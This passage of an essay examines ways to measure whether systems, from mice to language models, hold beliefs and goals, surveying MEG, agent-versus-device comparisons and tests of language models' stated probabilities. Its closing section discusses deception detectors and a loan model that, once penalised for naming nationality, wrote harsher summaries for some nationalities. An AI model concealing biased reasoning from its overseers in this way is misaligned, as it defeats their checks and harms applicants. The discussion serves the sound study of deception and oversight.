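Dennett's lectern supposedly believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This belief and desire fail both definitions in the table, because "it stays put" is simpler and reconstructs the whole record of where the lectern has been. If people occasionally bump into the lectern, "it stays put" no longer reconstructs the whole record, and the definitions give different results. Ladyman and Ross's definition, as restated, then counts the lectern's beliefs as a real pattern as long as their description is shorter than that of the record. Suñé and Martínez's definition still excludes them, because they add nothing to "it stays put". The same reasoning probably excludes the beliefs of McCarthy's thermostat, since "on when a degree too cold, off when a degree too warm" predicts as much in fewer words.

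Brown and Jones's rival interpretations of Ella are harder to exclude. In 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, each makes 100 mistakes, and they disagree 100 times. Recording where Brown went wrong takes about 469 bits given only his predictions, but about 379 bits given Jones's as well, because half of Brown's mistakes fall in the 100 cases where the two disagree and the other half are scattered among the remaining 900. Each interpretation therefore adds about 90 bits of information to the other, so neither makes the other dispensable. Suñé and Martínez's definition leaves Dennett's tie between the two interpretations in place, whereas on McAllister's reading of Ladyman and Ross, at most one could be real.

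The result may be different for a chess computer than for Ella. If the computer's program is shorter than a statement of its goals and information, the goals and information are dispensable, because the program gives every move exactly. But this comparison ignores how long the program takes to run, and saving that time was the main reason for using the intentional stance. Suñé and Martínez say that readers who prefer logical depth, which takes running time into account, can use it throughout their definition. The goals might then be indispensable, because knowing which moves are sensible could save some of the computation needed to predict the program's choice.

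Their definition handles gerrymandered goals well. Take the claim that a mouse wants food on Mondays. Wanting food is a simpler goal that already covers Mondays, so the restricted goal is dispensable. A fragment of a random string isn't dispensable in this way, because the whole string is always more complicated than the fragment. Wanting food until the end of 2030 is also dispensable, even though it fits every meal the mouse has eaten so far. Projectibility can't yet separate this goal from wanting food, because the two predict the same behaviour until 2031.

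## If any behaviour fits some goal, how can one measure whether goals predict it?

With enough clauses like the mouse's "until the end of 2030", someone could write a goal that fits any behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest that a rock on a slope might have the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Their other example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and so does very well if that is its goal.

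If every system fits some goal, a good fit doesn't distinguish mice from rocks, and most cases are less clear than Dennett's lectern.

Computer scientists have the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a system's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and look for one under which the system could not have chosen better acts. Abel and colleagues cite an early result showing that a utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because all outcomes are then equally good.

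The zero function is trivial because any behaviour fits it, so it can't be used to predict what a system will do. Only one course of behaviour fits the rock's goal of doing exactly what it does, but that goal is trivial too, because nobody can state it without already knowing what the system will do.

### A world made to fit

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, worked out how general the problem is. They describe a system only by its behaviour, meaning the probability of each act after each possible history of acts and inputs. A theorist imagines an environment that receives the system's acts and supplies its inputs. At every step the environment also produces a signal, "success" or "no success", which the system never sees. If no other system would have a better chance of at least one success in this environment, the theorist may treat the system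 as believing that it is in this environment and as having success for its goal. The system's real environment may be quite different.

Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. The theorist can imagine an environment in which no system ever succeeds, so all systems do equally well, as they do under the zero function.

A more demanding test is whether a system is the only best one for some environment, so that its beliefs and goal fully determine what it does. McGregor and colleagues show that all deterministic systems, which always do the same thing after the same history, pass this test, and no others do. For any deterministic system, one can imagine an environment where success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything else. A system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic systems, and if the mixture does as well as possible, so does each system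 in it, which means the random system is never the only best one. For example, if it is optimal to toss a coin between left and right, it is also optimal always to go left.

The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also describes an exception for systems with limited abilities. Its example of the exception is a version of the absent-minded driver problem from game theory. In a simple form, a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. His best policy is to turn off at each exit with a probability of one half, which succeeds one time in four. No other policy does as well without a memory.

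The framework also shows how the beliefs we ascribe depend on the goal. Suppose a system's first step has a 90 percent chance of succeeding and leading to room X. Otherwise it fails and leads to room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. In X, act A would bring a second success, and in Y, act B would bring the first. The system needs only one success, so it should choose B, even though it is probably in X. We can describe the system from this point on in two ways that both predict B. If we keep the same goal, we have to say that the system believes it is in Y. If we change the goal so that only the first success counts, we can say that it thinks it is probably in X.

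McGregor and colleagues call their result on deterministic systems "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it counts against hopes of recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. A rock passes the more demanding test, just as a chess computer does. They also admit that their framework doesn't show which of a system's many interpretations is the most natural or useful.

### Charging for the goal

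One way to rank interpretations is to count the bits needed to state the goal and correct the wrong predictions. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 100 times, with cheese on one side each time, and goes to the cheese 80 times. Suppose also that anyone reading the description knows where the cheese was, and that stating that the mouse wants cheese takes ten bits. Specifying the 20 exceptions then takes about 100 × H(0.2), or 72 bits, where H is the binary entropy function.

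| Description of the mouse | Bits for the goal | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal (bit map) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| It is indifferent to every outcome | A few | 100 | Over 100 |
| It wants cheese | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| It wants to make exactly these 100 choices | 100 and a few more | 0 | Over 100 |

The two trivial goals fail here because neither gives a shorter description of the choices than the bit map. The indifferent mouse's goal is short to state but doesn't help predict the choices, so they must still be listed in full. The tailor-made goal predicts every choice, but stating it requires listing them all.

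Using the goal of getting cheese to predict the mouse's choices saves about 0.28 bits per choice, so it takes about 36 choices to offset the ten bits used to state the goal. If the mouse always chose the cheese, the goal would save one bit per choice, and ten choices would be enough. If stating the goal took 30 bits in a different language, the first mouse would have to make about 108 choices. McGregor and colleagues' theorem guarantees that every deterministic system has a goal that specifies its behaviour, but not that the goal takes fewer bits to describe than the behaviour.

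A fair test has to compare the goal with a good mechanical description, because a goal can be a shorter description than the bit map without being the best one. For example, "it turns towards the smell of cheese four times in five" is about as short as "it wants cheese" and leads to the same wrong predictions.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison with probabilities. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by the utility function it tries to maximise. They start with three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program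 that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as an agent. Although it only reacts to the position on the board, its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go.

Their method considers many possible devices and many possible agents, and gives each a weight before seeing any behaviour. In the general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ (with *l* for ℓ). Multiplying this weight by the probability that the description gives to the observed acts, and adding up the results for all devices, gives a total *D*. The same sum for agents gives *A*. If devices and agents start with a probability of one-half each, then after the observations

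probability of an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

This is another way of counting the bits needed to state the goal. A ten-bit goal gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so it starts 1,024 times less likely than a description that takes no bits, and only better predictions can make up the difference. For the mouse, the goal takes 82 bits and coin-tossing takes 100, and this 18-bit difference favours the goal by odds of over 200,000 to one.

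Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as an agent, the triangle wants one of the balloons and makes the best move towards it, apart from occasional mistakes. The method averages over all possible rates of mistakes. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, and therefore 4²⁴, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁴, deterministic rules. The device model has to learn the triangle's usual move in each situation, so it predicts poorly when the triangle keeps meeting new ones.

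The table gives the length of each description, where shorter is better. Lengths are in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
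| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The slow trip to the blue balloon counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon is hard to reach, so a triangle following simple habits would be unlikely to get there. The change of balloons counts only if agents can change their goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent description grows to 92.1 nats and the device description is shorter. Orseau and colleagues allow changes of goal but add a penalty for each one. By their formula, a change among four goals at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, so describing a random walk as a series of changes of goal makes the description long.

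The random walk shows a weakness of the method, which gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device. Listing its 100 moves, with four options each, takes only 138.6 nats, less than describing it as either a device or an agent. By Dennett's test, neither description captures a pattern, but the method assumes that one of them must be right. The verdict on the wall-following triangle also depends on the list of goals, which contained only the four balloons, so a triangle whose goal was to patrol the walls could not have counted as an agent.

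A deeper difficulty arises when the devices include every possible program. One such program consists of the goal plus a planner that works out how to achieve it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and the agent description is shorter by at most the length of the planner, which is a fixed number of bits. Counting running time as well as length removes this limit, because the device description then includes the time spent planning. But the agent description's planning time is not counted, and Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the utility function to compensate.

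Doubling the penalty seems arbitrary. Predicting a chess player by looking for good moves takes work, and it would be more natural to count that work too. The amount of work depends on the predictor, since a grandmaster finds good moves more easily than a beginner. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer's knowledge and computing power, and call the probability "subjective".

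*Formalising the intentional stance 2* questions whether Orseau and colleagues' method can tell agents from non-agents at all. Orseau and colleagues agree that every physical system can be described as either. Their method only compares how well the two descriptions predict its behaviour, given the weights. This is also their best answer to the no-go theorem.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

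*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. This comparison does not include a rival device.

To measure whether a goal predicts behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues need to know what the goal predicts for a system that pursues it imperfectly. Suppose a mouse chooses between three corridors, one of which contains cheese, and picks that one 80 percent of the time. The goal gives us no reason to expect one empty corridor more than the other, so we should predict 10 percent for each. In general, MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, among those that achieve a given average utility.

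For a single choice, we can find this policy with a standard method from calculus. We maximise the entropy, −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), while holding the average utility fixed and making the probabilities add up to one. This gives log π(*a*) = β*U*(*a*) + a constant, and therefore

π(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*))

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of act *a* and the sum runs over all the available acts *b*. The number β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best act. When there are several choices in a row, the utility of an act also includes what the system can expect to achieve afterwards, assuming that it goes on making mistakes.

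Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the average improvement over chance at the value of β that predicts best. For one choice among *n* acts,

MEG = max over β of E[log π(*a*) − log(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over what the system really does. For a series of choices, we add up the improvements.

In the earlier example of the mouse with two options, suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The probability that the mouse goes to the cheese is then 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.8 when β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of its choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each option a probability of ½ would yield log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

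0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, the same amount the goal saved on each choice earlier. Over 100 choices, the mouse's MEG is 28 bits, compared with 18 under the earlier method, because MEG doesn't subtract the ten bits needed to state the goal. Leaving those bits out makes sense if we choose the goal before watching the mouse.

MEG ranges from zero to the sum of log *n* over all the choices. This upper limit grows with the number of choices and options, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. The zero function scores zero because it predicts random behaviour whatever β is. A goal that the system can't affect also scores zero. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a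 negative score instead. The version they use measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident.

If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that scores highest, but this brings back the triviality problem. Suppose we have ten of the mouse's two-way choices and 1,024 possible goals, each of which recommends a different series of ten. One of them will fit perfectly, even if the mouse chose at random. Specifying that goal takes ten bits, as many as it appears to save in describing the choices.

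MacDermott and colleagues deal with triviality mainly by restricting what the goal can be about. If utility can depend on the acts themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its goal can be to perform those acts. They therefore measure goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up. This restriction helps less if the outcomes record the acts, as footprints in snow do. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

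The first experiment with MEG used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns with the goal in the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes pushes the system towards the cliff. The experiment replaced between 10 and 90 percent of a good policy's moves with random ones. The MEG score fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose, both for the real goal and for the best goal that a small neural network could find.

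The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the real goal fell, even though the policies were optimal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. The score for the best goal that the network could find stayed high. An optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so it appears to have the narrower goal of reaching only those, which is harder to achieve by accident.

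These experiments show that MEG works as intended on policies whose goals the researchers already knew, but not how well it would find an unknown goal in a more complicated system. The search can also miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower limit on the score. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be too slow for many large problems. It also requires trying other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

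The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. *Discovering Agents* suggests changing the situation to see whether the system adapts. A rock might happen to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. This test catches accidental successes that a measure based on a single pipe would miss.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw goals at random instead of choosing one to fit the behaviour. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is to come from picking a random utility function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. With ten states and four possible acts in each, there are about a million deterministic policies, so a random pick has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any given one. If random utility functions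 lead to a policy ten times in a million, it scores about ten. A goal written to fit one policy hardly raises the score, because a random draw rarely produces that goal.

Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate these scores in randomly generated problems of this size. Policies that stayed in the same state tended to score lower. This suggests the measure could underrate a system whose goal is to stay where it is, such as a guard at a gate.

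### Reading beliefs from the mechanism

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we already know how a machine works inside, and ask whether we can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs. They don't compare predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the state of the world.

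To interpret a machine in this way, we imagine a POMDP and assign each of the machine's internal states a set of probabilities about the imagined world. When an input moves the machine into a new state, that state's probabilities must be the ones Bayes' theorem gives, and the machine's output must always be the best action given its current probabilities.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If *m* is at least 0.1188 and the next input is 1, the new state is 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60). The rule is only arithmetic, but we can treat *m* as the machine's belief about an imagined world, namely the probability that this world is in the first of two states.

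Suppose *m* is 0.5, so that the machine outputs 2. In the imagined world, this act leads to the first state with a probability of 0.5 if the world was already there and 0.4 if it wasn't, or 0.45 overall. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the first state after input 1 is therefore

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

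The machine's rule also gives 9/5 − 72/62.5 = 0.648. Biehl and Virgo take the imagined world from a problem E. J. Sondik solved in 1978 and use his solution to show that the outputs are optimal.

The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true, because the imagined world may differ from the real one. But the updating has to follow Bayes' theorem exactly, so a mouse that only roughly keeps track of the cheese would fail the test, even if "it wants cheese" predicted its behaviour well.

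Consistency also doesn't solve the triviality problem. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world that copies the machine's internal state and rewards whatever output the machine gives in that state. The machine then has accurate beliefs about this world and always chooses the rewarded output. To exclude this interpretation, we would again need to count the length of the imagined world's description against it, since that description has to include the whole machine.

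### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese can't do better than one wandering about. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, so every route is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole. They conclude that the definition behind MEG is too permissive, because it lets a mouse count as pursuing things it can't affect.

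But MEG is zero when nothing the mouse does makes a difference, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge for the maze without cheese. They object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. A better test would put cheese in the maze, so that the mouse's actions can make a difference.

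Another objection is that the mouse's goal can be specified in many ways. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which version is right.

Experiments can settle many of these questions. If we swap the cheese for bread and the mouse still comes running, "it wants food" explains this without the exception that "it wants cheese" would need. When two goals lead to the same predictions in every situation we can test, counting the length of their descriptions favours the shorter one. If they are equally short, there may be no fact about which of them the mouse has. Dennett accepted this kind of indeterminacy for Ella, who is much more complicated than a mouse.

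Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be anticipating that reasoning. They point out that the calculations for such problems grow exponentially, while MEG treats the system as a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't make the measure subjective, because a quantity that is hard to calculate can still have a definite value.

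More generally, they say that a score describes how well a model fits a system, so it depends on both. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that before we can decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose where it ends and its environment begins, what counts as causing its own acts, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a "reference frame". The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The boundary goes around both when the person uses the stick as part of the body, and between them when the person examines it as an object.

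The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at walking speed relative to the train and much faster relative to the ground, and anyone who measures either speed carefully will get the same result. In the same way, once researchers have fixed the environment, the possible acts and the goal, they will all get a score of 0.19 nats for the mouse. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that Dennett's view could provide a principle for choosing one, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best.

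Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't object to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they apply. They are right that a score means little without those assumptions, and that a researcher who chooses the assumptions after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look purposeful.

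The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but there is no general rule for converting goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues prove a rule for one special case. The mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only through where the mouse and the cheese end up. So, by their rule, if one researcher considers every possible goal about those final positions and another considers every possible goal about getting the cheese, the first will find a score at least as high as the second's.

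## Do beliefs predict what language models say and choose?

A mouse in a maze has so few options that researchers can list them all before they score how well a goal predicts its choices, but a large language model can produce almost any text. Such a model is a neural network that a company trains first to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, and then to give helpful answers, as chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do. The model sometimes states beliefs, but an observer learns little from an answer such as "I think it will rain" unless the model's other answers fit with it.

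The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that for a language model to meet this standard, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it must be coherent and relatively simple, and must predict its behaviour without dividing it into too many separate minds.

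Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think the main open question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an easier case, a program that uses a language model to run a character. The character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so the intentional stance predicts that it will plan one. This prediction is more informative than Dennett's prediction about his lectern, because the program might have lost track of the party. A stricter test would infer a belief from some of a model's answers, rather than take a goal from a written description, and use that belief to predict the model's other answers.

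### Sixteen questions about one patient

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ran a test of this kind on nine models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used three kinds of case, each with one unknown fact:

- The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and blood pressure. Does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
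- The model reads part of the transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. Is a certain player a werewolf?
- The model reads a description of a social science experiment. Was the average result higher in condition A than in condition B?

Each of the nine models answers sixteen questions about every case. With 500 cases of each kind, that makes 216,000 answers. Three questions ask how likely the unknown fact is. The model answers one with a number, one with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

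Twelve of these decisions come in matched groups of three. In one group, the model has to decide

1. whether to screen the patient, if it should do so when the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent;
2. whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not;
3. whether to screen the patient, if missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

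If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth accepting when *p* is above one third. In the last question, the average loss is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening loses less when *p* is above one third. A model that maximizes its average result should therefore give the same answer to all three questions. The other groups work the same way with thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

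Smolin and Wilder then suppose that the model has a single degree of belief about each case, a number *z* between 0 and 1. They never observe *z* directly. They infer it from the answers, using a formula for the probability *P* that the model says yes to a given question:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

The numbers α and β describe the question and stay the same for every case. Together they set the latent belief at which the model is as likely to say yes as no, and β determines how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose that point is a latent belief of one third. If β is 4, a model with a latent belief of 50 percent says yes 94 percent of the time, and one with a latent belief of 20 percent says yes 6 percent of the time. If β is 1, the figures are 67 and 33 percent, so the latent belief is much less useful for predicting the answer.

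They also require β to be positive, so that a higher latent belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such a restriction, the single number *z* could fit any behaviour, for the same reason that we can find some goal to fit what any rock does. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions allow 8,192 patterns of answers, and we could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices and assign a different pattern to each. If a higher *z* can only turn a no into a yes, the thirteen decisions can produce at most fourteen patterns, apart from noise. A model that followed every instruction exactly would produce only five patterns in the twelve matched decisions, because its answers would depend only on where its belief lies relative to 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent.

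The restriction also follows from how beliefs are supposed to guide choices. If screening is worth more when the patient is ill than when healthy, its expected value rises with the probability of illness. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that the general form of this condition holds even for agents that maximise utility only roughly. They let utility depend on the act and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's profile, which rules out goals chosen only to fit the model's choices.

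### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder kept back about a fifth of the cases for testing, roughly 100 for each model and domain. For each of these, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and predicted the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about probability from the decisions.

Their main measure is concordance, which is computed over pairs of patients where the model chose to screen one and not the other. It is the share of pairs in which the predicted chance of screening was higher for the patient the model chose to screen, so guessing scores 0.5. For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers still tended to change in the right direction as the latent belief rose,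 but the relationship was weak and noisy.

Smolin and Wilder also tried using two latent numbers for each case and, separately, more flexible curves. Neither change predicted the answers noticeably better. This is good evidence that one number is enough for these questions, because if a language model had separate and unrelated habits for bets and for screening, two numbers should have predicted its answers better.

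In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of answers they had not used to fit the formula. They calculated each question's threshold from its instructions and used the same α and β for all the matched decisions. They fitted the formula to two of the three wordings (a threshold, a bet or a penalty for errors) and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains. They also predicted answers for which both the wording and the domain were new. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining about 60 to 80 percent of the variation, but were much less accurate for weaker models.

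An observer may not need many answers to infer the latent belief. In the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This percentage counts only the concordance above 0.5. For example, if the other answers combined had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone had 0.86, the percentage would be 0.36/0.40, or 90 percent.

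Even a model that is predictable in this way can contradict itself. Smolin and Wilder imagine one that gives an event a 60 percent chance but refuses a 2:1 bet on it, although the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. We can still predict when the model will accept if it consistently refuses until its latent belief reaches a fixed threshold, such as 70 percent. Weaker models often did need a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, as a cautious human gambler might. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

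### Would a risk calculator pass?

A hospital's risk calculator might do very well on the kidney questions. It would use a fixed formula to calculate a probability from the patient's profile and compare it with each threshold, so that probability would perfectly predict all its decisions. McCarthy would presumably ascribe beliefs to the calculator, as he did to his thermostat, but we could also predict its decisions from the formula alone. High concordance in a single domain is therefore weak evidence that the intentional stance offers anything special.

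The transfer between domains is stronger evidence. The curves that Smolin and Wilder fitted in two domains still worked in the third, whereas a formula based on age and blood pressure is useless for predicting who will vote against whom in Werewolf. Dennett claimed this portability for the intentional stance.

They don't measure how much work the stance saves compared with a mechanical prediction. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that the only way to predict a network's response to a given input from its billions of weights is to run the network. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the nine models, has about 70 billion weights, and it does roughly one multiplication per weight to produce each word or part of a word. An answer of 400 words or parts of words therefore takes about 28 trillion multiplications. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, claims that the lower stances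 hardly help someone trying to get useful answers from a model, but it doesn't compare how much work each stance takes.

An observer who uses beliefs to predict a model still has to run it at least once to get an answer from which to infer *z*. In a strong model, one stated probability can then replace up to fifteen further runs. That saving is useful but tiny compared with the one in Dennett's Game of Life. For a single new question, it is usually easier to ask the model than to predict its answer.

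The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. The experiment covers only single decisions about one yes-or-no fact, and most of the instructions give the model a goal, so the results provide little evidence about goals a model might have of its own. Smolin and Wilder also left out every case in which they couldn't automatically read all sixteen answers. This removed 37 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases but hardly any for the strongest models.

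### Probabilities that don't add up

Other researchers have found that language models' stated beliefs are inconsistent. Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs and concluded that the models' confidence doesn't match their actions. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models' beliefs, expressed as probabilities, break the rules of probability.

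Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch in medical decisions. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to choose an action. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about whether the patient is ill, also knowing the action shouldn't help predict illness. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30 percent chance of illness and recommends treatment for half of them. If 40 of the 100 patients it would treat are ill, compared with 20 of the other 100, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

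A program that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that actions changed in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Across four medical settings, they found that the models' actions revealed information that their stated beliefs had left out, though only a small amount in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using latent beliefs and found that the actions of highly capable models revealed little additional information.

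*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often break basic rules of probability when researchers ask for their beliefs in separate conversations. Two of these rules are that the probabilities of all possible answers should add up to one, and that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules within a single conversation. When models had to answer without reasoning first, they also failed to revise their probabilities correctly after seeing new evidence.

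Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, implies that nobody should expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose a model puts the chance that a biased coin lands heads at 60 percent. If heads would raise this estimate to 70 percent and tails would lower it to 45, the expected new estimate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60 percent, which matches the current one. If tails would lower it only to 55 percent, the expected new estimate is 64 percent, and the model should have raised its estimate before the toss. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language models broke this rule in simple artificial experiments.

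These findings conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they seem to, because a latent belief can predict decisions well without obeying the rules of probability exactly. Suppose a model says in one conversation that there is a 30 percent chance that Jamie is a werewolf, and in another that there is a 75 percent chance that Jamie isn't. These should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 105. The second answer implies a 25 percent chance that Jamie is a werewolf. Both 25 and 30 percent lie between 20 and 33.3 percent, so they lead to the same choice in all twelve matched decisions. Concordance also depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that halved every probability it stated could still score perfectly.

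The studies also use different tasks. Smolin and Wilder prompt the model to reason before it answers, but they never give it new evidence about a case and check how far its belief moves. Their positive results therefore don't show that models learn from evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. The results agree for weaker models, since Smolin and Wilder also found that these models treated equivalent bets and decisions differently. Earlier work cited in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

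People break the same rules, and in Dennett's recipe the predictor relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality when predictions fail. The evidence supports ascribing rough degrees of belief to capable models, but not treating the exact percentages as reliable.

### A lie or a change of mind?

Smolin and Wilder kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the question. A prompt can also change the setting, for example by asking the model to play a character or giving it new background information. If the model then contradicts an earlier answer, it may be lying, or its belief may have changed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often hard to tell which. They want clear examples of deception to test a lie detector on, but they found that some prompts seem to change the model's beliefs, so a false answer to such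 a prompt may be honest.

They think it is difficult at best to establish what a current model believes and intends, and that there may sometimes be too little evidence to settle it. One difficulty is that a simple habit can look like a plan. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

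Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to judge loan applications, using data biased in favour of certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it planned to hide what it was doing or whether training had only given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the prompt in ways that should affect the model's beliefs and seeing whether its actions change to match.

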